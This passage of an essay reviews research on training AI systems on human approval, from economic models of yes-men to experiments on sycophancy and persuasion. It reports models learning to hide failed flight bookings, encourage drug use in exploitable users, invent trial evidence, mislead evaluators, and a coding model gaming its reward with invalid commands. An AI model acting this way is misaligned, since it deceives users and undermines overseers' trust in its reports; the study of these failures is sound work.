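Staff can befriend and persuade a supervisor, which they can't do with a count of billable hours. They can also wear a supervisor down, since someone who has objected to the same fault ten times may let the eleventh pass. Economists call effort directed at the evaluator *influence activity*. Milgrom and Roberts distinguished productive kinds, such as extra work on tasks the evaluator can see, from unproductive ones, such as personal favours. Both kinds work only if the evaluator has discretion, which is a reason to use fixed rules where judgement would add little.

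*Subjective Performance Evaluation, Influence Activities, and Bureaucratic Work Behavior* (de Janvry, He and colleagues, 2023) tested for this among 3,785 junior civil servants in rural China. Each had a two-year contract and two supervisors, and most wanted a permanent post, which depended on a good evaluation. The researchers picked one of the two supervisors at random to give the evaluation that counted. They told some civil servants at the start of the year which supervisor it was, and kept it secret from the rest until the end. They did not tell the supervisors in either case.

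When civil servants knew which of their two supervisors would evaluate them, that supervisor rated them higher than the other did, and they put more effort into tasks that the evaluator had assigned. When they did not know, the gap between the ratings disappeared and their work improved on a range of indicators. De Janvry and colleagues found firm evidence that civil servants redirected their work towards the evaluator, but only suggestive evidence of personal favours.

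Keeping the evaluator's identity secret probably helped because the two supervisors had partly different priorities, so the safest course was to do work that both valued. Secrecy would do less to discourage flattery that works on almost everyone. It is also impossible when users rate their own conversations, because the evaluator is the person the chatbot is talking to.

### Why subordinates agree with the boss

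Even a boss who dislikes flattery can end up surrounded by people who agree with them. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) attributes this to the need to make staff work hard. The Overcoming Bias blog post *Why Yes Men* describes the model roughly as follows.

1. A boss needs to know a quantity, such as the ideal budget for an advertising campaign. A worker can estimate it, and estimates it better by working harder.
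2. The boss has a rougher estimate. Nobody will ever learn the true figure.
3. The boss therefore rewards the worker for reporting a figure close to the boss's own. This does encourage work, because both estimates tend to be near the truth, so a more careful estimate is usually closer to the boss's.
4. The worker can also earn the reward by finding out what the boss thinks and reporting something closer to that.

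Suppose the worker's research points to a budget of $100,000, but the worker suspects that the boss favours $80,000. The typical error is $10,000 in the worker's research, $20,000 in the boss's estimate, and about $22,000 in the worker's guess at that estimate. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, and the worker has nothing else to go on, the most accurate report is $98,000. The report that earns the most is about $90,000. The boss cannot reverse the adjustment without knowing what the worker thought the boss's view was. A worker who knew the boss's estimate exactly would repeat it and skip the research.

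The same could happen when raters can check an answer only against their own beliefs. They may sincerely want the truth and still train a system to agree with them. Prendergast finds that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay so that its workers stay honest. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be to collect feedback without training on it.

Other economists dispute how general the problem is. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, show that a contract can be designed to secure both effort and honest reports. A post on Overcoming Bias notes that a boss in Prendergast's model should hide their opinion until the worker has reported, but real bosses with yes-men usually make their opinions known. One explanation it offers is that these bosses' own superiors judge them by whether their staff agree with them. An annotator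 rating someone else's conversation can hide their opinion more easily than a user who has just written "I'm fairly sure that...".

*Yes Men in Tournaments* (Nyman and Cummins, 2013) finds that competing for rank can itself make employees agree too much with preconceived ideas. Raters who choose the better of two answers also create a competition, so comparing answers may be no safer than scoring them individually.

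An adviser may also give distorted advice when they want almost the same thing as the decision-maker. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) models an adviser who shares most of the decision-maker's goals but ignores the benefit to her of rejecting every project. Because she may reject them all, the adviser sometimes recommends a project that looks better to her, even when both would gain more from another.

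### Correction against optimisation

Whether people's ability to adapt is enough depends partly on how fast they adapt compared with the system. In the earlier example, the system divides its effort between quality and impression, and b measures how strongly impression sways the user. Suppose users start at b = 4 and halve it after each round of feedback. If the system finds no new kinds of flattery, the true value users receive rises from 2.83 to 4.47 and then to 5.66. But the system may find more effective kinds between rounds, which would raise b again.

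| Effect of new flattery on b between rounds | Value in round 1 | Value in round 2 | Value in round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.83 | 4.47 | 5.66 |
| Raises it by half | 2.83 | 3.51 | 4.20 |
| Doubles it | 2.83 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| Triples it | 2.83 | 2.00 | 1.37 |

When new flattery doubles b, users gain nothing, even though they learn something every round. When it triples b, they end up below the 1.53 that maximising watch time gave them in the earlier comparison, assuming the system finds no new way to inflate watch time. The system usually has more chances to improve than the users do. In the simulations in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025), the system went through 6,000 training steps between batches of preferences. Developers can slow the system's improvement by training it for less time on each batch, or by penalising movement away from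 the previous version more heavily.

Users can only learn to discount tricks they notice. Anyone can reread an assistant's compliments and compare them with the quality of its advice. But an assistant that suppresses error messages may leave no trace, and a Sears customer might never learn that the old brakes were fine. If nobody discovers the trick, b stays at 4 however many rounds of feedback the developers collect, so more frequent feedback can't replace an inspection.

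Adaptation can also make things worse when the system changes the evaluator's judgement. Bob, the user who came to love conspiracy theories, would revise his ratings every month, and each revision would reward the recommender for having changed his tastes. A fixed metric has an advantage here because it does not change with his tastes, although it could lock in his old ones.

People who can change their standards are therefore harder to game than a fixed metric when tricks are discovered quickly, the system changes slowly between checks, and evaluators' standards improve with experience. The case for a fixed metric is strongest when people see little of the work or the system can influence their views, provided the metric itself is hard to exploit.

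### Reward models do not adapt

A reward model trained once on human ratings is a fixed metric. It rewards flattery as much as the raters did when they gave their ratings, however often the system repeats the same compliment. People who have since learned to recognise the system's tactics have no effect on its training. The system can't befriend a reward model as it might a person, but it can exploit the model's errors over thousands of steps without anyone objecting.

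Those errors tend to grow as training proceeds. Wolf and colleagues explain that training moves the system's answers away from the ones used to build the reward model, which then has to score unfamiliar text. The usual remedy is to collect new preferences on the latest answers, retrain the reward model and repeat. In their simulations, this reduced the exploitation without ending it. However, another model with fixed standards stood in for the raters, so the simulations could show the reward model learning to match those standards more closely, but not whether raters would learn to recognise a trick.

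Fresh ratings make feedback adaptive again only if the raters have had a chance to learn. A new annotator who sees one flattering answer for half a minute may like it as much as the last annotator did. Someone who has followed the system's advice for six months knows more about how the advice turned out, but the system has also been influencing them throughout that time.

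## Experiments that train AI systems on people's approval

The theory leaves open whether ordinary training leads models to exploit the gap between what people approve of and what is good for them. Researchers have tested this by training language models to win approval and then checking how they did it. Most of these experiments use other language models to simulate people, because training needs many thousands of ratings and it would be unethical to encourage real users to take drugs. But one study had human evaluators assess its trained models, and one company updates a model several times a day using its customers' responses.

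### Training on simulated thumbs-up ratings

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small chatbot model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to please simulated users. The model already had safety training and at the start behaved well in almost every situation. Another copy of the model simulated the users in three of the four settings, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini simulated them in the fourth.

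RLHF usually needs someone to compare two answers to the same request, but users of a chatbot mostly rate one answer at a time. Williams and colleagues therefore used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from single ratings and needs no reward model. They repeated this cycle until satisfaction stopped rising:

1. Simulated users talk to the latest version of the model and rate the conversations.
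2. The researchers keep the best-rated and worst-rated conversations, as if users had pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down.
3. KTO makes the model more likely to give the answers that users liked and less likely to give the ones they disliked.
4. The new version talks to users, and the cycle begins again.

In the third step, let r be the logarithm of the ratio between the new version's probability of giving a particular answer and a reference version's. Let z be the average of r over the new version's own answers. Training with KTO pushes 1/(1 + e^−β(r − z)) up for a liked answer and down for a disliked one, where β is a positive constant. The curve flattens at both ends, so the push weakens once an answer's probability has moved a long way. KTO is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge gains and losses from a reference point and care less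 about each additional gain or loss.

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for something harmful that the user badly wants to do, such as taking drugs | Encourage it |
| Booking assistance | The impression that nothing has gone wrong | Hide failed bookings, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | A good time after trying something risky, such as smoking | Leave out the risks, so that more users try it |
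| Political questions | Agreement with the user's views | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

The booking setting is the clearest case of a rater who sees only part of the work. A user asks the assistant to book a flight. The assistant calls a booking tool, which returns an error, but the user sees only what the assistant writes. If the assistant admits the error, the user tends to give a bad rating. In training, the model learned to avoid that by telling users that the booking had succeeded, asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather, or carrying on as if nothing had happened and requesting more details. This closely resembles the suppressed error messages in Lang and colleagues' theory, except that nobody worked out the best policy in advance. KTO reached it through random variations on the model's usual answers.

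Harmful behaviour appeared within a few cycles and grew more extreme. Models from Google's Gemma-2 family, including one with 27 billion parameters, developed it too.

### When only a few users reward bad behaviour

In those runs every user would reward bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues call such users *gameable* and accept that most people seeking help with an addiction are probably not like that, so they repeated the therapy experiment with a mix of gameable and other users. Background notes for the gameable users suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, while notes for the others described independent people who would rate honest advice highly.

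Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did this without needing notes that openly called the users gullible.

A made-up example shows how training on average ratings can reward a model for harming a small minority. Suppose the 2% of users who are gameable rate encouragement 0.9 and honest advice 0.4, while the other 98% rate encouragement 0.1 and honest advice 0.8. A model averages 0.116 if it encourages everyone, 0.792 if it is honest with everyone, and 0.802 if it encourages only the gameable users. Averaging protects the majority, because harming them would lower the score substantially, but it doesn't protect the minority. Harming the minority raises the average by only 0.01, which a developer watching average satisfaction could easily overlook.

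Standard safety tests could also miss this behaviour. On public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% gameable users scored no worse than the original model. When the researchers let a model from the therapy experiment reason privately before answering, its reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. Sometimes the reasoning included plans to manipulate users for their own good.

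In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) tested how far this depends on the model and the setting. They trained 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on adapted versions of the therapy, advice and political settings, with half the users gameable. Their training method, GRPO, has the model write several answers to one request and reinforces those that score above the group's average. A harmful answer that the model almost never writes therefore has little chance of being reinforced. KTO, as Williams and colleagues used it, picks the best and worst of 160 conversations, so a rare harmful answer is more likely to be selected for training.

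In the therapy setting, larger models exploited gameable users less, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation. In the advice and political settings they exploited them more, with correlations of +0.81 and +0.72. Telling the model in the advice setting that it was a therapist removed the positive relationship there. Eshuijs and colleagues suggest that larger models respond better to an explicit cue for caution, but are also better at detecting a validation-seeking tone and catering to it.

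Two medium-sized models without safety training became highly exploitative in the therapy setting, while chat models of the same size mostly did not, so safety training seems to have limited exploitation more than size did. It also helped that models could earn higher ratings by asking the simulated users questions. The larger models earned high ratings while encouraging harm much less. This fits the weaker version of the objection's third premise, that a system finds a harmful way to win approval if one is within reach and training rewards it. But the researchers could not predict from a model's behaviour before training how exploitative it would become. Three of the models showed no sign of exploitation at first but differed widely in how exploitative they were by the end.

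### Safeguards during training

One of the two remedies Williams and colleagues tried was mixing ordinary safety examples into each training cycle, in some runs until these made up 75% of the data. In the therapy setting this hardly reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on the safety tests, so the model looked safer than it was.

Their other remedy was a veto, in which GPT-4o-mini read the conversations before training and discarded those it judged harmful, however highly users had rated them. This often reduced harm, but none of the four versions they tried worked best in every setting. In the therapy and political settings, the veto removed much of the obviously bad material, but the model could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that got through. In the booking setting, the veto stopped the false claims of success, but the model learned to talk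 users out of booking instead, which GPT-4o-mini was worse at recognising as harmful.

The veto, like Shapira and colleagues' automatic detector of agreement, is a proxy that training can exploit. The subtler trick may still do less harm, since a traveller who decides to stay at home because of the weather is better off than one who turns up at the airport without a ticket.

### Winning over an audience

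An advertiser only needs better ratings than its competitor. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to compete in this way. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, or social media posts about real news stories. For each subject, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini, chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the winner. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful throughout.

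The table gives results for the version with comments. GPT-4o checked whether the sales pitches misrepresented the product and whether the messages in the other two tasks contained disinformation.

| Task | Model | Contests won against the untrained model | False messages before | False messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
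| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The best-known figure from the study is a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media. This is the rise from 1.7% to 4.8% in the table, or from about 17 posts to 49 out of 1,024. One post put the death toll of a bombing at 80, while the article reported at least 78. In the same task, Llama's posts became more popular and contained less disinformation.

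The sales result is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The summary pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different versions of the training. The version that increased sales by 6.3 points raised misrepresentation by 5.7%, and the version that raised misrepresentation by 14.0% increased sales by 5.9 points. The 14.0% rise is about three more misleading pitches per thousand. GPT-4o's three checks of the untrained Llama's pitches differed by more than that, flagging between 1.8% and 2.5% of them as misrepresentation.

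El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies. Populist rhetoric in campaign statements and misrepresentation in sales rose again, by averages of 19% and 18%. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media fell slightly. Competing for approval therefore worsened some kinds of message fairly consistently, but whether it produced more falsehood depended on the audience.

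*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect when the reward was for changing someone's mind. The study used records of criminal trials at the Old Bailey in London between 1674 and 1913. A small model played the prosecutor and had three turns to convince a simulated juror of the defendant's guilt, using a fixed list of evidence. Its reward was essentially the increase in the juror's stated probability of guilt. Any evidence not on the list was false, so inventions were easy to spot.

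Before training, the prosecutor invented about one claim per trial against a stubborn juror, who began at a 10% probability of guilt. After 100 training steps, it invented more than six. The juror's stubbornness may have encouraged this, since by the end of training nearly every trial before that juror contained invented evidence, compared with 73% of trials before a neutral juror, who began at 50%. Someone who is hard to persuade but cannot tell good evidence from bad gives the system more reason to invent evidence. Users who become harder to please may likewise get more flattery, unless they also learn to recognise it.

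Logical argument also persuaded the juror, so the model could earn the reward without lying, but the reward did not distinguish lying from arguing well. As far as the researchers could tell, not all the lying was deliberate. Later versions of the model were worse at recognising invented claims when asked directly whether they were true. The best remedy combined guidance on acceptable tactics, a few examples of honest persuasion and a penalty for dishonest tactics. Training the model to detect fabrications did not reliably make it more honest.

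### Human evaluators, and a disputed result

None of this shows that the trained models would fool a person. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training could have this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models on two tasks with known right answers. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program.

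They trained the reading model once with a reward model built from human judgements of similar arguments and once with a general one built from votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare chatbots. For programming, they had noticed that human evaluators usually ran two or three simple tests, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem.

Then 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience judged answers the model gave before and after training, without knowing which were which. Readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. Programmers had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements. The last column of the table covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

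| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose while the share of correct answers barely changed. Wrongly approved answers increased by 24.1 and 18.3 percentage points, which the paper's summary gives as percentages; the relative increases are about 59% and 62%. Carelessness does not explain the increases, since readers used their full three minutes in both conditions and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The reading model had learned to invent more convincing evidence and to argue more consistently for wrong answers. The programming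 model wrote code that was hard to follow but passed the evaluators' simple tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead of approval, answers improved and the models fooled evaluators far less often.

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll set out to build on this work and found serious problems in its code, which they reported in 2026 in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). During training, the code cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models never received the passages, so they could not score answers for correctness. The model being trained therefore could not learn to answer correctly, and training could reward little except sounding convincing. When they reran the original set-up, the trained model chose "A"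 almost every time or "B" almost every time.

They fixed the version with the general reward model by giving both models the full passage. They also switched to a newer model that could handle long texts and had it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas the original model had stayed at about 50%. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text does not fully explain the original result.

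Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with human evaluators or retrain either the other reading model or the programming model. But they found that the code had cut off roughly a third of the programming problems, and that a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because human evaluators in practice also work with shortened texts and limited information. The critics point out that the paper mentions none of this. The reply is more persuasive for the reward model than for the model in training, because raters often judge an answer without reading the source, but few developers would knowingly train a model on questions about a text it is not given.

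The human results still matter because the readers had the passages and approved more wrong answers after the model's training than before. The experiment shows that a model trained under a judge that cannot check the facts can become better at misleading people who could check them but are short of time. It doesn't show that RLHF usually has this effect when the model and the judge have the information they need.

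The critics accept that the incentive to mislead people is real in theory, and they say it has already caused trouble in deployed systems trained on user feedback. (Carroll also co-led the study with simulated users.) Their doubts concern feedback from paid annotators. As Williams and colleagues explain, a model normally has no information about the annotator who will rate its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. A user's messages, however, give the model information about the person who will rate it. This difference matters for the proposal to ask affected people, because their feedback often comes from the conversation they have just had.

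### Training on real responses

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* describes how Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, who develop the coding tool Cursor, turn users' responses as they work into rewards for its model, Composer. The team can release an updated version every five hours. In live tests of one model trained this way, the share of its edits that users kept rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

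Composer also learned two ways to game its reward. The developers had been throwing out examples in which the model gave an invalid command, so it learned to give invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. The developers noticed that it was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

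Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is a bigger risk with real users but harder to get away with, because people trying to finish their work complain, and each attempt to cheat serves as a bug report. The two examples only partly support this. In both, the model exploited the way the company counted responses, not a weakness in the users' judgement, and the developers found the second problem through monitoring. If the model wrote code with a security hole that nobody noticed, users would keep the code and the developers would have no complaint to learn from.

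Existing records of human choices also provide a check on the simulations. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of comparisons between chatbot answers, using a language model to grade how far each answer validated what the user had said. In Chatbot Arena, people preferred the more validating answer in 28.4% of comparisons and the less validating one in 19.8%, a gap of 8.6 points. The rest were ties. The gap was slightly larger, at 10.6 points, among paid workers who rated answers as if they had written the requests. It was only 1.5 points among annotators recruited in five countries for a study of differing values. Much of the preference concerned cases where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

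Real people thus favour flattery much less than the simulated users in the therapy setting. But in Chatbot Arena, where people judge answers to their own questions, the gap rose to 23.4 points when the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, compared with 3.4 points for the paid workers and −2.3 points for the annotators in five countries. This pattern fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that sycophancy is worse when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, although the collections differ in many other ways. Even a slight preference for flattery may be harmful, since strong optimisation can amplify it, as in Shapira and colleagues' model.

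### What simulated raters can and cannot show

Simulated raters let researchers change one thing at a time, such as the share of gameable users, and let a model try harmful tactics without hurting anyone. The experiments show that ordinary training can find a weakness in raters without anyone telling the model to look for it. They don't show how common the weakness is, because the researchers wrote it into the raters' instructions. Williams and colleagues concede that their advice setting is unrealistic, but argue that a small gameable minority would be enough. Their argument is good where the model can recognise that minority from what they write, but weaker where it has no information about the person who will rate it.

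The choice of simulated rater can also change the result. Eshuijs and colleagues found that their simulated users' ratings agreed poorly with those of a second language model, which they attributed to satisfaction being subjective. Their measure of harm is better supported, since it agreed with three human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model using AI judges whose instructions either emphasised or played down values such as supportiveness and empathy. Inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher when the instructions emphasised these values than when they played them down. They had chosen values likely to favour flattery, and values chosen at random raised agreement in some cases and lowered it in others.

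El and Zou made the most direct comparison with people. Their simulated customers preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches 55.9% of the time, and human participants preferred them in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). The simulation therefore closely predicted the pitches' average appeal, but the comparison did not test whether people would penalise false claims. One trained model described a watch case as silicone although the product description never mentioned the material. A real customer who found that the case was not silicone could return it and leave a bad review, but a participant who chose that pitch would never receive the case. El and Zou note that real users may know enough to penalise invented claims.

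In all these simulations, the raters keep the same standards from one round to the next. The user with the failed booking never gets to the airport, so they never give the kind of later rating used in hindsight feedback, which would expose the lie. Simulated users also don't grow attached to a chatbot over months of conversation. The experiments may therefore understate some dangers and overstate others.

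*CharacterFlywheel* found that the ratio of positive to negative ratings from real users varied greatly between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model trained to predict the ratings could do well by recognising the kind of conversation, without judging the quality of the answer. The model also gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed before the answer arrived.

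## Experiments on what people approve of and what they notice

In the training experiments above, the system changed and the people were mostly simulated. Other researchers have instead given real people a chatbot with a fixed manner, either agreeable or critical, and measured how people rated it and how the conversation affected their judgement. Their results are evidence of how much people like flattery, which is roughly what b stands for in the effort example, and of whether they notice it.

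### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, put 11,587 questions and statements to 11 models, including GPT-4o and models from the Llama family. They then used a language model to work out how often the answers endorsed what the user had done or planned to do, leaving out answers that took no clear position. The material came in three sets:

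- **General requests for advice.** People endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was "48% higher".
- **Posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are in the wrong.** The forum had ruled against every poster in the set. The models took the poster's side in 51% of cases.
- **Statements describing harmful or dishonest acts**, such as copying a supervisor's signature onto a document. The models endorsed 47% of them.

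The paper's summary says that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, which Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reported as a chatbot being 49% more likely to do so. The number is more likely a gap in percentage points. It matches the average of 48, 51 and 47, and a chart in the paper presents the first two as differences from human rates of 39% and 0%, though a percentage increase from 0% cannot be calculated. If so, the models endorsed the user about 87% of the time on general advice, more than twice as often as people did. A 48% relative increase would give only 58%.

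The human rate on the forum posts is 0% because of how the researchers chose the posts, although Cheng and colleagues report similar findings with other baselines, such as the judgements of paid online workers. The comparison also cannot show that training on ratings caused the agreement. The models are older than today's best, but the experiments on people go out of date more slowly.

### One conversation about a dispute

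Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being the person the Reddit forum had found at fault in a dispute, but did not know the verdict. They read one reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a real dispute from their own past with an agreeable or a critical chatbot. The agreeable chatbot endorsed users about as often as commercial chatbots did.

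The table gives the estimated effect of agreement, compared with criticism, on a seven-point scale.

| Participants' answers | First imagined dispute experiment | Second imagined dispute experiment | Real dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or put things right | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
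| Likelihood of coming back for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants also trusted the agreeable adviser more. When they wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement.

A developer who saw only the last two rows would conclude that the agreeable chatbot was somewhat better. The results are direct evidence for the objection's second premise, that people's approval can differ from their interests. The evidence is weaker for the real disputes than for the imagined ones, because nobody had established who was at fault in them and some participants may have been right to feel more certain. The researchers also measured participants' willingness to apologise but did not check whether anyone did.

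Both advisers took a side. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because participants often read neutral replies as agreement. The gap could therefore have arisen because agreement made people more certain, because criticism made them less certain, or both.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, built a neutral chatbot by having a second model remove affirming language from the first one's answers. In a three-week trial, people who used an agreeable chatbot felt more certain of their views than people who used a challenging one, but no more certain than those who used the neutral one. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, one agreeable conversation about a conflict did not make participants blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a neutral conversation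 did. Part of the effect Cheng and colleagues found therefore probably comes from the benefit of criticism. Someone who is in the wrong is still worse off with a chatbot that never criticises than with one that does.

### The answer depends on the question

Hall and Hart (2026) had 438 people choose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discuss it with one of three chatbots. One validated their thinking, one challenged it, and the third was a popular model with its usual settings. *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article about the experiment, reports that people who talked to the validating chatbot liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. People who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more. They also wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more depth, which Hall and Hart took as a sign of mental engagement.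 The popular model had much the same effects as the validating one.

Longer replies may not indicate better thinking, since someone who feels attacked may write at length to defend what they already believe. But a feedback form that asks people whether they enjoyed a conversation would favour a different chatbot from one that asks whether they learned from it.

Ibrahim and colleagues found something similar when 500 participants each had short conversations with three unlabelled chatbots, one agreeable, one neutral and one challenging, in random order. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% picked the agreeable one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than other participants to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. Those who picked the challenging chatbot more often praised its objectivity.

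| What people judged | Which chatbot did better | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Wish to use it again | Agreeable | Cheng and colleagues; Hall and Hart |
| Quality of the reply | Agreeable | Cheng and colleagues |
| Helpfulness of the conversation | Agreeable | Ibrahim and colleagues |
| Practical advice and new perspectives | No clear difference between agreeable and neutral | Ibrahim and colleagues |
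| How much they learned | Challenging | Hall and Hart |

Answers to general questions about quality and helpfulness seem to reflect how pleasant the conversation was more than answers to narrower questions do. A developer could therefore reduce the reward for flattery by asking narrower questions. But the answers would still be a proxy. A system trained on whether people feel they have learned something could become good at producing that feeling.

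### Changing people's minds

A rater can also go wrong by believing a false claim. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had people talk to chatbots that tried to change their political opinions, and checked the accuracy of nearly half a million of the chatbots' claims. Chatbots with extra training in persuasion were up to 51% more convincing than those without it, according to LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views new study finds*. The most convincing arguments were full of facts and evidence, but the more information they contained, the less accurate it tended to be. People in this study had the same weakness as the simulated juror in the Old Bailey experiment, so it is not just a quirk of simulation.

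In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. Participants gave an opinion on a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two invented food supplements. A third of them then read cards that favoured one option. The rest talked to the model, which was secretly instructed to argue for one side. One version was also instructed to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency, and the other was instructed not to deceive. Afterwards, participants could back their view with part of their bonus payment.

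The results differed by subject:

- **Finance.** Both versions of the model changed more minds than the cards did, and got more people to stake money on their choice.
- **Public policy.** Both versions changed opinions more than the cards, but did not clearly affect donations.
- **Health.** Only the version with manipulative instructions reversed more people's preferences than the cards. The other version was worse than the cards at strengthening a preference people already had.

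The health cards, which were made to look like reviews from other consumers, were unusually persuasive, and participants found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health. It would therefore be hasty to conclude that people are more careful about their health than their money. Results also differed between India and the other two countries on most measures. Indian participants were more likely to commit money on health and policy, even though the conversations strengthened their beliefs less often.

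Using manipulative tactics more often did not reliably make the model more persuasive. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of its replies contained a manipulative tactic when it was instructed to use them and 8.8% when it was not, yet the two versions were about equally persuasive. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt tended to produce less change, while those that disparaged other people tended to produce more. These are only correlations, and the model may have turned to guilt when someone was already resisting. Still, they suggest that people can withstand some crude pressure. Optimising on the outcomes would tend to remove the tactics that fail and keep the ones that work.

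### Whether people notice

If people could recognise flattery, they could discount it in their ratings. Dan Jurafsky, senior author of the study by Cheng and colleagues, says users know that chatbots flatter but are "not aware" that it makes them more self-centred and morally dogmatic (Stanford University, 2026). Participants also judged the agreeable and critical advisers to be equally objective, so knowing that chatbots generally flatter did not help them spot it in the conversation they had just had.

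When discussing politics, people may even misjudge which chatbots are biased. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments in which 3,285 people discussed political topics with chatbots. Participants regarded the flattering chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as highly biased, according to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*. A button for reporting bias could therefore penalise chatbots for being candid.

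In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people eleven scenarios, each with two chatbot answers. One answer was neutral, and the other contained a *dark pattern*, a tactic that steers people towards something they might not otherwise choose. Participants readily noticed false claims of authority, commercial agendas, intrusions on privacy and agreement without reasons. They often missed flattery, politeness and wordiness, which resemble ordinary chatbot behaviour, and were more likely to miss them when concentrating on a task or doubting their own judgement. Most resisted the tactics they saw as deceptive, but a smaller group accepted or even preferred some of them because they found them comforting, convenient or entertaining.

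This was an easier test than everyday use, where people have no neutral answer for comparison. The sample is also small, but earlier research on websites found something similar. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment by Luguri and Strahilevitz in which subtle dark patterns more than doubled sign-ups to a dubious service and often went unnoticed, while aggressive ones provoked a backlash.

Telling people that the adviser is an AI does not seem to protect them from flattery. In their second experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Those who believed it came from an AI trusted it less and rated it lower, but the reply affected their judgement just as much. A lower rating therefore doesn't show that someone has resisted the advice.

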